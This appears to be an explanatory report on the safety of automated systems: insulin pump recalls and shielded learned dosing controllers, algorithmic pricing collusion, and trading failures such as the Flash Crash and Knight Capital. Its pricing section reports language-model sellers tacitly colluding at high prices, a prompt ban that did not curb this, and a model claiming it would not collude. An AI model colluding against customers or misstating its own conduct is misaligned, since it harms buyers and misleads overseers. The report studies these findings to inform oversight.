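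The best estimate is that participants spent about half an hour less in range each day, but the data are consistent with anything from an hour and a half less to 25 minutes more. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the two results as similar. That is fair for the best estimate, but diabetes specialists commonly treat a change of five percentage points as meaningful, and the interval includes a loss of that size. Participants had also used the system with announcements for three months before they stopped making them, so the result may not apply to people who start without them.

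Early studies of Medtronic's Vivera algorithm, which Close Concerns also reports, suggest a somewhat larger effect. Users spent 74% of the time in range with no announcements and 78% to 79% when they could choose to give boluses. This gap of four or five points is a weaker estimate than CLOSE IT's because it comes from feasibility studies, but it lies within the CLOSE IT interval.

Announcing meals may help so little on average because people are bad at it. They forget, they miscount carbohydrates, and sometimes they take insulin for a meal they then don't eat, and the dose can't be withdrawn. Removing the human input removes these errors along with the information. The loss is probably larger than average for a wearer who announces every meal accurately, and there may be no loss for one who usually forgets.

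In January 2026, CamAPS Liberty, a fully closed-loop mode for people with type 1 diabetes, received the CE mark that allows sale in Europe. Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* describes it as a more proactive version of an existing hybrid algorithm. In the results it reports, users did better than on pumps without automation but did not reach the usual goal of more than 70% of time in range. When the companies announced the feature, Close Concerns asked what fallbacks it had and whether anything would return the user to manual mode.

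Someone on a fully closed-loop system who has not counted carbohydrates for a year is a weaker fallback than a hybrid-system user, who doses for meals every day. In *Fully closed-loop systems*, a review of the open-source experience, Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) report that these systems also need expert configuration and cope poorly with sudden changes in insulin sensitivity, such as during exercise.

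The American company Insulet is starting with type 2 diabetes, in which most people still make some insulin. In March 2026, the FDA allowed it to begin human trials of its fully closed loop, and the main trial will enrol up to 350 adults. In an earlier study of 24 people, participants averaged about 68% time in range without meal boluses.

### Recalls and the danger of stopping

Stopping is the safe response to a fault in many machines, but stopping an insulin pump can make a person with type 1 diabetes seriously ill within hours. Their body makes almost no insulin, and the pump supplies no slow-acting insulin as a reserve.

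Tandem's Mobi pump shows that a mistaken stop can cause serious harm. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which summarises an agency notice of 25 November, some of these pumps raise a blockage alarm when nothing is blocking the insulin. The pump then suspends delivery until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

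Other Tandem recalls help to separate faults that stop the pump from faults in the dosing decision.

| Fault | Type | Effect | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blockage alarms, Mobi (2026) | False detection | Insulin stops until the wearer responds | 1,248 serious |
| False motor failure, Mobi (2025) | False detection, in software | Insulin stops | 4 serious |
| Faulty speaker wiring, t:slim X2 | Hardware | Insulin stops and the pump no longer works | 59 |
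| Crashing phone app, t:slim X2 (2024) | App software | The battery drains and the pump shuts down | 224 |
| Misread glucose trends, Control-IQ+ (early 2025) | Dosing error | Too much or too little insulin | Not stated |
| Unexpected correction bolus, Control-IQ+ (August 2025) | Dosing error | Too much insulin | Not stated |

The figures for the false motor failure come from MedTech Dive, and those for the speaker and the phone app from the FDA. They show that stops can injure many people even when the dosing algorithm is working correctly. They are counts of reports, without the number of pumps in use, so they don't show which fault was most likely to hurt a given wearer. They also don't show that stopping is worse than misdosing, because the dosing recalls come without injury counts.

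False blockage alarms are partly a result of detecting real blockages early. MiniMed clamped the tubes of 32 Flex pumps and timed the alarm. It typically came after 7 minutes at 15 units an hour, 1 hour 52 minutes at 1 unit an hour, and almost 43 hours at 0.05 units an hour. In each case, about two units of insulin were due to be delivered before the alarm. The alarm therefore depends on how much insulin has failed to arrive, so the delay is longest for people on very small doses, often children. A more sensitive detector would shorten the delay but probably raise more false alarms.

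The pump also can't resume delivery two hours after a blockage alarm, as it does after a stop for low glucose, because insulin can't get through a tube that really is blocked. The remaining protection is the wearer's response, which is weakest at night.

Both dosing errors arose where the dosing software takes in data from the sensor, and neither involved a broken part. A test of the software or the sensor alone could easily have missed them. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), which covers 85 Mobi pumps, describes the first error. When the sensor temporarily lost its connection and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, Tandem's dosing software, Control-IQ+, filled in the glucose trend incorrectly and could then give too much or too little insulin. The fault lay in how the software handled missing data, which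 is itself a kind of fallback. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists the second error, which could produce an unexpected correction bolus in pumps paired with the Dexcom G7 sensor.

After the first dosing error, Tandem told wearers to turn off Control-IQ+ and keep using the pump on its programmed rates. For the false motor failure, which stops the pump itself, the FDA told wearers to switch to their backup method, usually injections. A good fallback plan has several levels, and wearers should drop only as many as the fault requires. Switching off the whole pump because its algorithm misreads a trend would guarantee a dosing error that might not otherwise have happened.

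### Learned controllers on simulated patients

Researchers are now testing controllers that learn their dosing policy, including language models. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, trained a controller by reinforcement learning and then fine-tuned two small language models to imitate it and explain each dose in plain words. The explanation plays no part in approving the dose. Fixed software checks every proposal:

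- It cuts any dose that would take the insulin on board above a limit for that patient.
- If glucose is near or below 100 mg/dL and falling faster than about 2 mg/dL a minute, it blocks everything except basal insulin.
- If the dose contradicts the explanation, for instance a large bolus beside the words "glucose is falling rapidly", it switches to a low basal rate and alerts a person.

The first rule, the limit on insulin on board, provides most of the prevention. Glucose that falls from 100 mg/dL at 2 mg/dL a minute reaches 70 in 15 minutes, long before a bolus given at 100 would have its main effect. The second rule can therefore keep the low from getting deeper or lasting longer, but only the first could have prevented it.

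Sarkar tested the system on 20 virtual patients who ate without announcing their meals. Glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL counted as a *failure*. For comparison, the last row shows ordinary pump therapy, in which the simulated patient announces meals but makes realistic errors in counting carbohydrates.

| Controller | Time in range, adults | Failures, adults | Time in range, adolescents | Failures, adolescents |
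|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |
| Original learned controller | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Ordinary therapy with meal announcements | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0% |

The language model did better than the controller it had learned from. Sarkar suggests that turning doses into words smoothed out the most extreme ones, but the results don't separate that effect from the effect of the safety checks. Compared with ordinary therapy, the language model kept adults' glucose in range for longer but failed more than four times as often, and in adolescents it did worse on both measures. The fixed limits evidently did not make its doses as safe as ordinary therapy. Sarkar calls the work a pre-clinical simulation study and does not present it as evidence that the system is ready for patients.

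A controller can also do badly on new patients after doing well on the one it learned from. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms that learn under explicit safety constraints, each on a single virtual patient, and tested the resulting policies on nine others. The agents recommended boluses and meals while the basal rate stayed fixed. The safety constraints that held in training did not carry over to the new patients. For seven of the algorithms, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points; with one called CPO, it fell from 87% to 77%. The eighth performed poorly even on its training patient, with 37% time in range. A manufacturer would train on many patients, so the drop in a commercial product might be smaller.

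Kwon and colleagues then placed two kinds of *shield* between the policy and the patient. One used fixed thresholds for glucose and insulin on board, like the low-glucose stop in existing pumps. It often made control worse than no shield because it corrected high glucose aggressively, overshot, and recommended food for the resulting low, causing large swings. The other shield forecast each candidate dose's effect on the particular patient and steered the policy away from doses predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL. For one common algorithm, this raised time in range by 8 points in type 1 diabetes and by 14 in type 2. In patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, time in range rose with three algorithms, but glucose became more variable.

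The forecasting shield has a mathematical guarantee. If the forecast is at most ε too high with probability 1 − α, and the shield allows only doses whose predicted minimum is at least 70 + ε, then glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. Here ε is 10. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so if α is 1%, the forecast could still be more than ε too high for about three of an agent's 288 daily decisions. The guarantee also covers only the forecast period, which was tested up to two hours ahead, while insulin can act for eight.

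The shield used in practice is also weaker than the one in the theorem, because it makes risky doses less likely instead of forbidding them. Kwon and colleagues switch off its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary advice to eat. Below 60 mg/dL, a simple rule takes over, blocks all insulin and calls for sugar.

None of these results comes from a clinical trial. In Kwon's study, the forecaster was trained on data from the same simulator that produced the test patients, so its training data covered similar physiology. Real patients fall ill, exercise, and wear sensors that slip. Simulators are an inexpensive way to find bad controllers, and failure in one is strong evidence against a design, but success is much weaker evidence for it.

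### Changing an algorithm that people have adapted to

An update can be dangerous even when it corrects a mistake. Suppose a bug makes a pump give 20% less insulin than it should. Over some weeks, the wearer and clinician notice the high readings and adjust the settings to increase the doses by 25%, which makes them right again (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). When the manufacturer fixes the bug, the same settings give 25% too much insulin.

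When Screven and colleagues rewrote Trio's algorithm in another programming language, they decided to immediately correct errors in facts, such as the amount of insulin on board, because every other calculation depends on those facts. They mostly left errors in estimates, such as the wearer's current insulin sensitivity, to be corrected gradually later, because people had tuned their settings around those errors.

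The researchers first ran the new version in the background on eight people's systems. It received the same inputs as the old version 736,480 times but didn't affect dosing. The outputs differed in 0.01% to 1.22% of cases, depending on the part of the algorithm. Such *shadow running* finds disagreements safely, but it can't show their effects, because the next reading always reflects the old version's dose. So for the largest disagreements, they also simulated the following 24 hours with each version in control.

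Both versions of the algorithm kept 30 virtual patients in range for 84.9% of the time. In at least 99% of paired readings, the difference between versions carried little or no clinical risk, which met the threshold for equivalence that Screven and colleagues had set themselves. However, 1% of a day is still about 14 minutes, and rare differences deserve attention because they can change the dose. In one case, a discrepancy of less than 1 mg/dL in an intermediate value made the algorithm pick a different starting point for its meal forecast. One version then predicted a glucose level of 140 mg/dL and the other 223 mg/dL, and the version with the higher forecast gave a larger dose for a meal that was nearly over.

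For commercial devices in the United States, the FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, which is not legally binding, recommends that manufacturers analyse hazards from the patient, the device and its user, and treat the fallback mode as part of the design. A change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new application. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to instead ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, and then make the changes in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Under the agency's guidance for devices that use AI, first finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how each will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks.

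This suits algorithms that improve in small steps, but it means the review happens before anyone has seen the new version's results. A sensible plan for insulin pumps would test each update with the settings wearers actually use, because those settings may compensate for the fault that the update removes.

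## Algorithmic pricing and harm that no single price shows

When an insulin pump gives the wrong dose, the harm eventually shows in the wearer's own readings. A pricing agent can harm customers, whose losses the firm doesn't measure. If competing sellers' agents all settle on high prices, every firm's profits rise, and customers can't tell what they would otherwise have paid.

### Two hotels

Suppose two similar hotels stand across the road from each other, and each room they rent out costs them $20 a night. If one hotel charges p dollars a night and its rival charges r, it fills 100 − 3p + 2r rooms, so it loses guests when it raises its own price and gains some when its rival does.

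| Hotel A's price | Hotel B's price | A's nightly profit | B's nightly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $60 | $60 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $50 | $60 | $2,100 | $800 |

The *competitive price* is $40, because at that price neither hotel can earn more by changing its own price alone. The *monopoly price* is $60, which a single owner of both hotels would choose. Two separate owners would struggle to keep the price at $60, because either could earn an extra $500 a night by cutting to $50.

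They could agree not to cut prices, but such agreements are illegal. In *tacit collusion*, sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because each has learned that a cut will bring a costly response. If B answers A's cut by going down to $40 the next night, and A has to follow, A earns $400 a night less than before. Two such nights wipe out the $500 gain. But if B took a week to notice, A would gain $3,500, and B would have to keep its price down for nine nights to cancel that. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that software shortens the delay to almost nothing, which makes undercutting less attractive. The short delay that is good for an insulin pump therefore helps sellers keep prices high.

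No single price is enough to show the problem. A room at $55 is reasonable if costs have risen or a conference is in town, and nobody can look up the competitive price, because it depends on what guests would do at prices nobody has charged. If both agents raise their prices by $1 a day, they take 20 days to go from $40 to $60, and suppose both hotels earn more after every increase. A manager who reviewed each change would see a small increase followed by a higher profit.

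### How pricing agents learned to hold prices up

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can reach such prices by trial and error. They used *Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning, in a simulated market with two sellers. Each agent keeps a table of scores. A score estimates the present and future profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation, where the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period, the agent updates one of them:

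new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate α (0.15 in the main experiment) sets how much weight the agent gives each new result, and the discount factor δ (0.95) sets how much weight it gives later profit. The agent starts by choosing prices entirely at random, then gradually shifts to charging the price with the highest score. After 100,000 periods it still picks about two-thirds of its prices at random.

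The rival's behaviour affects the score through the last term. In the hotel example, cutting to $50 earns $2,100 tonight. If the rival then tends to go down to $40, the best score available in the next situation is low, which lowers the score for cutting. Nobody programs this into the agent. The agents knew nothing about demand, had no instruction to cooperate, and could communicate only through their prices.

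To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated what share of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the two hotels each earned $1,500, Δ would be 300/400, or 75%. Over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, the average was 85%.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because agents that learned badly might miss a profitable price cut. So the researchers waited until both agents had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both return to their learned behaviour. The rival cut its price in response, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut was unprofitable for the agent that made it. After a small forced cut, both agents at first lowered their prices further, which fits punishment better than a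 simple drift back to the earlier prices.

The researchers also tested agents in conditions where punishment would be ineffective. Agents with no memory of past prices can't respond to a price cut, and the prospect of later punishment hardly deters agents that place little value on future profit. Δ was small in both cases. With the discount factor δ at 0.35, it was 16%, and most of that could be due to the coarse list of available prices.

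### A year of nothing at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to the stations' margins, meaning the pump price minus tax and the wholesale price. Nobody had published a list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred which ones had. In the 2021 working paper, they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks of each other, which gave 3,323 adopters.

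Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for instance in how good their managers are. The researchers therefore relied on differences between brands. A station was much more likely to adopt if many others of its brand had, which probably had little to do with its own manager. Using this method, they estimated in the working paper that adoption raised margins by about 9% on average. Average margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, average margins did not change if only one adopted, and rose by 38% if both did.

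The estimates have changed between versions. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's researchers, give 15% for the average and almost 40% for markets where every station adopted. MSI (2024), in a notice for a webinar by Ershov, gives 30% for markets of two or three stations. The pattern is the same in each and is more informative than the exact figure. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

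The delay matters most for oversight. Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations whose number of price changes jumped made about nine a day afterwards, or some 3,300 in that year. A regulator who checked after six months would have found no increase in margins. A company that tried the software at one station whose rival didn't have it would also have found no increase, even if it ran the trial for years.

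In markets where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the algorithms had learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than the number of stations suggests. Only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes ended up with two adopters, and the data stop in December 2018, so the researchers could follow few of these markets for long after the first year. It is also unknown how the software learned. The agents in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. With mid-range settings, the average was 850,000, or about 260 years at nine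 price changes a day. So either the stations' software learned much faster, perhaps because it had first trained on old sales data, or something other than learned collusion raised the margins. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software company in the study.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025) that prices can stay high without any threat to punish price cuts, so a ban on software that responds to price cuts might not be enough. In their model, one seller uses a learning algorithm that in the long run does about as well as the best fixed price would have done. The other seller then chooses its pricing to maximize its profit against that algorithm. Prices end up well above the competitive level even if the second seller's prices never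 react to the first's.

In a simple example, two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, at whole-dollar prices, and one customer a day buys from the cheaper seller. Seller B charges $4 on half of all days and $10 on the others, at random, whatever seller A does. If A charges $3, it sells every day and earns $3 a day. If it charges $9, it sells only on B's $10 days but earns $4.50 a day on average, so A's algorithm learns to charge $9. B sells on its $4 days and earns $2 a day on average. The customer pays $6.50 on average, whereas ordinary undercutting would have pushed the price down to about $1. If B tried to win every day by charging $8, A would learn to charge $7, and B would sell nothing. A would be looking only for its own best price, not trying to punish B.

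Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for prices that sellers keep high through rewards and punishments. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) applies it to any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Customers pay the same either way, but a regulator who tests only for punishment would approve both sellers in the example.

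### Language models as sellers

A language model's training data already includes a lot of writing about pricing, so the model doesn't need thousands of trial periods. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market that Calvano's team used. They instructed each agent to maximise its long-run profit but didn't mention coordinating with the rival or avoiding price wars. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for its next decision.

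The agents reached prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on small differences in the wording of their instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. A manager comparing the two would have had no obvious reason to think either was risky.

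To find out why, the researchers searched the agents' plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the runs to an earlier period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran that period. The agents set substantially higher prices, whereas planting sentences about undercutting led to lower prices. Such notes can therefore raise prices, but the agents wrote them too rarely for them to be the whole explanation.

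GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 revision of the paper that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting. They also show that asking the model whether it would collude is no safeguard. When they asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered that it would not.

### Markets that mix models

Real competitors may buy their software from different companies. Lee (2026) tested this case in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using the cheapest current models from four developers. Four sellers competed for 200 periods, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows seven of the eleven combinations. A run counts as settled if prices hardly changed in the last 50 periods.

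| Sellers | Share of the monopoly gain (Δ) | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

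In most of the GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. Profits in the GPT markets were below the competitive level, so anyone who watched only profits would have mistaken this for fierce competition. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. They earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition, though they described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

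Once prices had settled, agents rarely punished rivals for undercutting them. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. A price-cut test like the one Calvano's team used might therefore miss agents that keep prices far above the competitive level.

Gemini agents opened with the highest prices and pulled up prices in their markets, but in the mixed markets DeepSeek and Claude agents priced a few cents lower and earned more. Lee notes that this is difficult for the law, because a court looking for the firm that led the increase will find one that profited little, while the firm that gained most only followed.

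Telling the agents not to collude may not help. *Institutional AI (2026)* studied language-model firms that choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism outside the agents did. This fits the case for operating limits that don't depend on the agent's own reasoning.

### How far the results carry over

Critics of the early simulations doubted that agents could learn fast enough. If the agents of Calvano and colleagues changed their prices every five minutes, the 850,000 periods they needed to learn would take eight years. Training them in advance helped only partly. When the researchers paired trained agents with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. Language models have largely removed this objection. In Lee's experiment, most markets that settled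 did so within the first 30 periods, or about a month for a shop that reprices daily.

The complaint that these markets are too simple is harder to dismiss. Calvano and colleagues found that random swings in demand lowered Δ from 85% to between 70% and 80%. When a competitor entered and left at random, Δ fell below 60%, and many price cuts became profitable. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold with noise and unequal demand, but they describe their market as simple. A harder test would give one seller lasting cost changes that its rival can't observe. The rival would have to guess whether a price cut reflects lower costs or an attempt to take its customers, and a wrong guess could start a price war. The German study covers a real market with all these complications, but it can't show what the software was doing.

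Differences between sellers, which were also expected to make tacit collusion difficult, did not prevent it in the Q-learning simulations. A large cost advantage for one seller lowered Δ only to 71%, and four sellers still reached 56%. In Lee's results, the market with one agent of each kind came close to the competitive price, but two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents did better than the average of the two single-model markets. These comparisons are shaky because, after correction for the number of tests, none of the effects of mixing was significant on Lee's main measure, although the drop in the fully mixed market was significant on a secondary one. Lee's results also all come from cheap models with one set of instructions. Together, these findings give no good reason to rely on variety as a safeguard.

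Pricing software can also benefit customers. In the German working paper, the highest prices at stations without local competitors fell by 1.2 cents a litre after adoption. Assad and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which better demand forecasts give sellers more reason to undercut each other. A ban on pricing software would prevent these gains, including in markets where the software does no harm.

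### Who could have noticed

A firm's manager is closest to the agent but badly placed to see the harm, because profits are up and every price is within the usual range. If the manager tries a lower price for a week, the rival's agent follows, profits fall, and the high price appears to have been right. Few managers look this closely anyway. According to Clark and Ershov, software companies say that a large majority of their customers let the algorithm run without human intervention.

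Having a manager approve each price may make little difference. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, hotel guests accuse Atlantic City casino hotels of keeping room rates high through shared pricing software. The complaint alleges that the hotels kept the final say but followed about 90% of the software's recommendations. Nobody has proved that figure. A federal trial court dismissed the case in September 2024, before the two sides had exchanged evidence, and the guests appealed. The Third Circuit, which issued its decision in July 2026, therefore had to decide whether the complaint described a violation of the law, not whether its allegations were true.

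Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show whether the managers were careless. They could have checked every rate against last year's and still accepted most of them because each looked reasonable. Rejecting the other 10% also wouldn't have protected guests much. If the software in the earlier example recommends $60 and the manager charges $40 one night in ten, the average price is still $58.

A company that supplies many competitors sees much more than any of them. Lawyers call an arrangement *hub-and-spoke* when competitors coordinate through such a shared supplier. American tenants brought more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, and the US Department of Justice sued it in 2024. The settlement that the department filed in November 2025 covers the data, the product and its supervision:

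- **Data.** RealPage may not use competitors' private data when its software calculates current rents. It may train its models on such data only once the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state.
- **Features.** It must remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or brought competing landlords' prices into line.
- **Monitoring.** It must accept a monitor appointed by the court.

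The 12-month rule deliberately delays data about competitors, so that a landlord's agent can't learn from what the others are charging this month. But it applies only to private data. German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, and the agents in the simulations had no private data about their rivals, so a settlement like this one would not have affected either case.

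California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers software in any industry. It applies to a *common pricing algorithm*, meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, or coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions, though they must still plausibly allege an agreement or coercion. Two hotels whose separate agents gradually and independently raised their prices to $60 would probably not be breaking this law.

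In its 2021 paper *Algorithms*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority held firms responsible for overseeing their systems effectively, including by monitoring them and assessing their impact. Unlike the Californian rules, this responsibility doesn't depend on finding an agreement, but it is much less specific. A firm that monitors only its own profits could believe that it complies. In the United States, Fish and colleagues report, Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

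Regulators can compare many markets, which no single firm can do. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators first take a census of who uses which software, and test suspect algorithms in simulated markets before firms deploy them. Calvano and colleagues add that an agency can demand a copy of an algorithm and rerun it, which was never possible with a human price-setter. For language models, the agency would also need the exact instructions and the same version of the model, and it should look at price levels as well as responses to price cuts.

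Comparing real markets is slower but doesn't require knowing how the software works. The German reporting rule helped, because researchers could use the public prices that algorithms use to track rivals to calculate margins at every station. Even so, the working paper reporting the rise dates from January 2021, about three and a half years after most adopting stations had begun using the software. At nine changes a day, a station would have changed its price about 11,500 times by then.

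## Automated trading and automatic stops

Margins at German petrol stations took about a year to rise after pricing software came into use. But a faulty trading program can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour, which is too fast for anyone to review its trades one by one.

### How a large order becomes many small ones

Suppose a fund wants to sell 100,000 shares in a company, and about 10,000 of the company's shares are traded each minute. If the fund offered them all at once, it would run out of buyers at the current price and have to accept lower and lower bids. So it uses an *execution algorithm*, which sells the shares in small pieces. Traders call the whole order the *parent order* and the pieces *child orders*.

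The simplest execution algorithms send equal pieces at regular intervals. Others send pieces in proportion to trading volume, on the theory that a busy market can absorb more. If the fund chooses a rate of 10%, the algorithm sells 1,000 shares after every minute in which 10,000 were traded, and the sale takes about 100 minutes.

The fund can't immediately tell how much its own selling lowers the price, an effect called *market impact*. Suppose each child order lowers the price by 0.01%, while other people's trades move it up or down by about 0.05% a minute. It takes about 100 orders to estimate the impact with a standard error half its size, and by then the sale is over. Some of the fall may reverse once the selling stops, so the fund learns the final cost even later.

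Finding out whether a trading strategy works at all takes far longer. If a strategy earns an average of 0.05% a day with a daily standard deviation of 1%, its average profit is only two standard errors above zero after 1,600 trading days, or more than six years.

Exchanges report every trade, so a firm should know its own position, meaning what it owns and owes, within a fraction of a second. But this depends on the firm's software matching each report to the right order.

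### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their final report that September. According to WatersTechnology's summary of the report, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an investor hedging a shareholding used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) put the value of the contracts at over $4 billion and noted that buyers were already scarce after a day of bad economic news from Europe.

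High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. According to the final report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm responded to this volume by selling faster, although few of the buyers meant to keep the contracts.

A simple model shows how volume can feed on itself. Let B be the number of contracts that other people would trade each minute anyway, and let k be the number of times each contract the algorithm sells changes hands, including the first sale. Total volume is then

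V(t) = B + 0.09 × k × V(t−1)

If B is 10,000, volume settles at about 11,000 a minute when each contract trades once, 18,200 when each trades five times, and 100,000 when each trades ten times. When k is above about 11, the algorithm's sales create more volume than they respond to, and volume grows until the algorithm runs out of contracts. In reality k changes from minute to minute, and in this model a burst of passing contracts around is enough to speed up the selling.

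Volume was a proxy for demand, but it stopped tracking demand during the crash. Measuring how far the price fell per contract sold would have shown the investor the problem. A minimum price would have paused the selling, and a cap on contracts per minute would have kept it from speeding up. According to the final report, the same investor had sold as many contracts earlier that year over more than five hours, using methods that took price and time into account. That averages at most 250 contracts a minute, compared with 3,750 if the 75,000 contracts sold during the crash took 20 minutes.

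An automatic stop at the futures exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and the futures price then steadied and began to rise. But the pause covered only the futures. According to Chilton, traders who profit from price differences between markets had already spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. Some individual shares had almost no buyers left, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from their levels moments earlier.

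The selling algorithm may not have been the only cause. Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit", and US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with distorting the futures market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because its software kept filling orders that it had already filled. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

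Knight's order router took in parent orders and sent child orders to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

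When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received this information. The router made the same mistake as the trading program that orders another 1,000 shares because it doesn't count those already on order, but repeated it for about 45 minutes. It turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

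Comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered would have revealed the fault at once, but the SEC found that Knight had no such check. If the 212 customer orders averaged 1,000 shares each, the router traded almost 1,900 times what customers wanted, 397 million shares in total. Before the market opened, 97 automatic e-mails also went out describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

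Knight had limits, but none that could stop the orders. One capped how far an order's price could be from the market price. It did not apply to these orders, and it would not have caught them anyway, because the problem was how many there were. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but that limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, including both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate at which these positions grew, an automatic version of the $2 million limit would have stopped the router within one second. At a tenth of that rate, it would have taken about eight seconds.

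Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged during heavy trading. While the router kept trading, the technology team tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where that code was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too. Restoring an earlier version is a common fallback, but here the earlier version contained the fault. Disconnecting the router would have been safer, but Knight had no procedure for when to do it.

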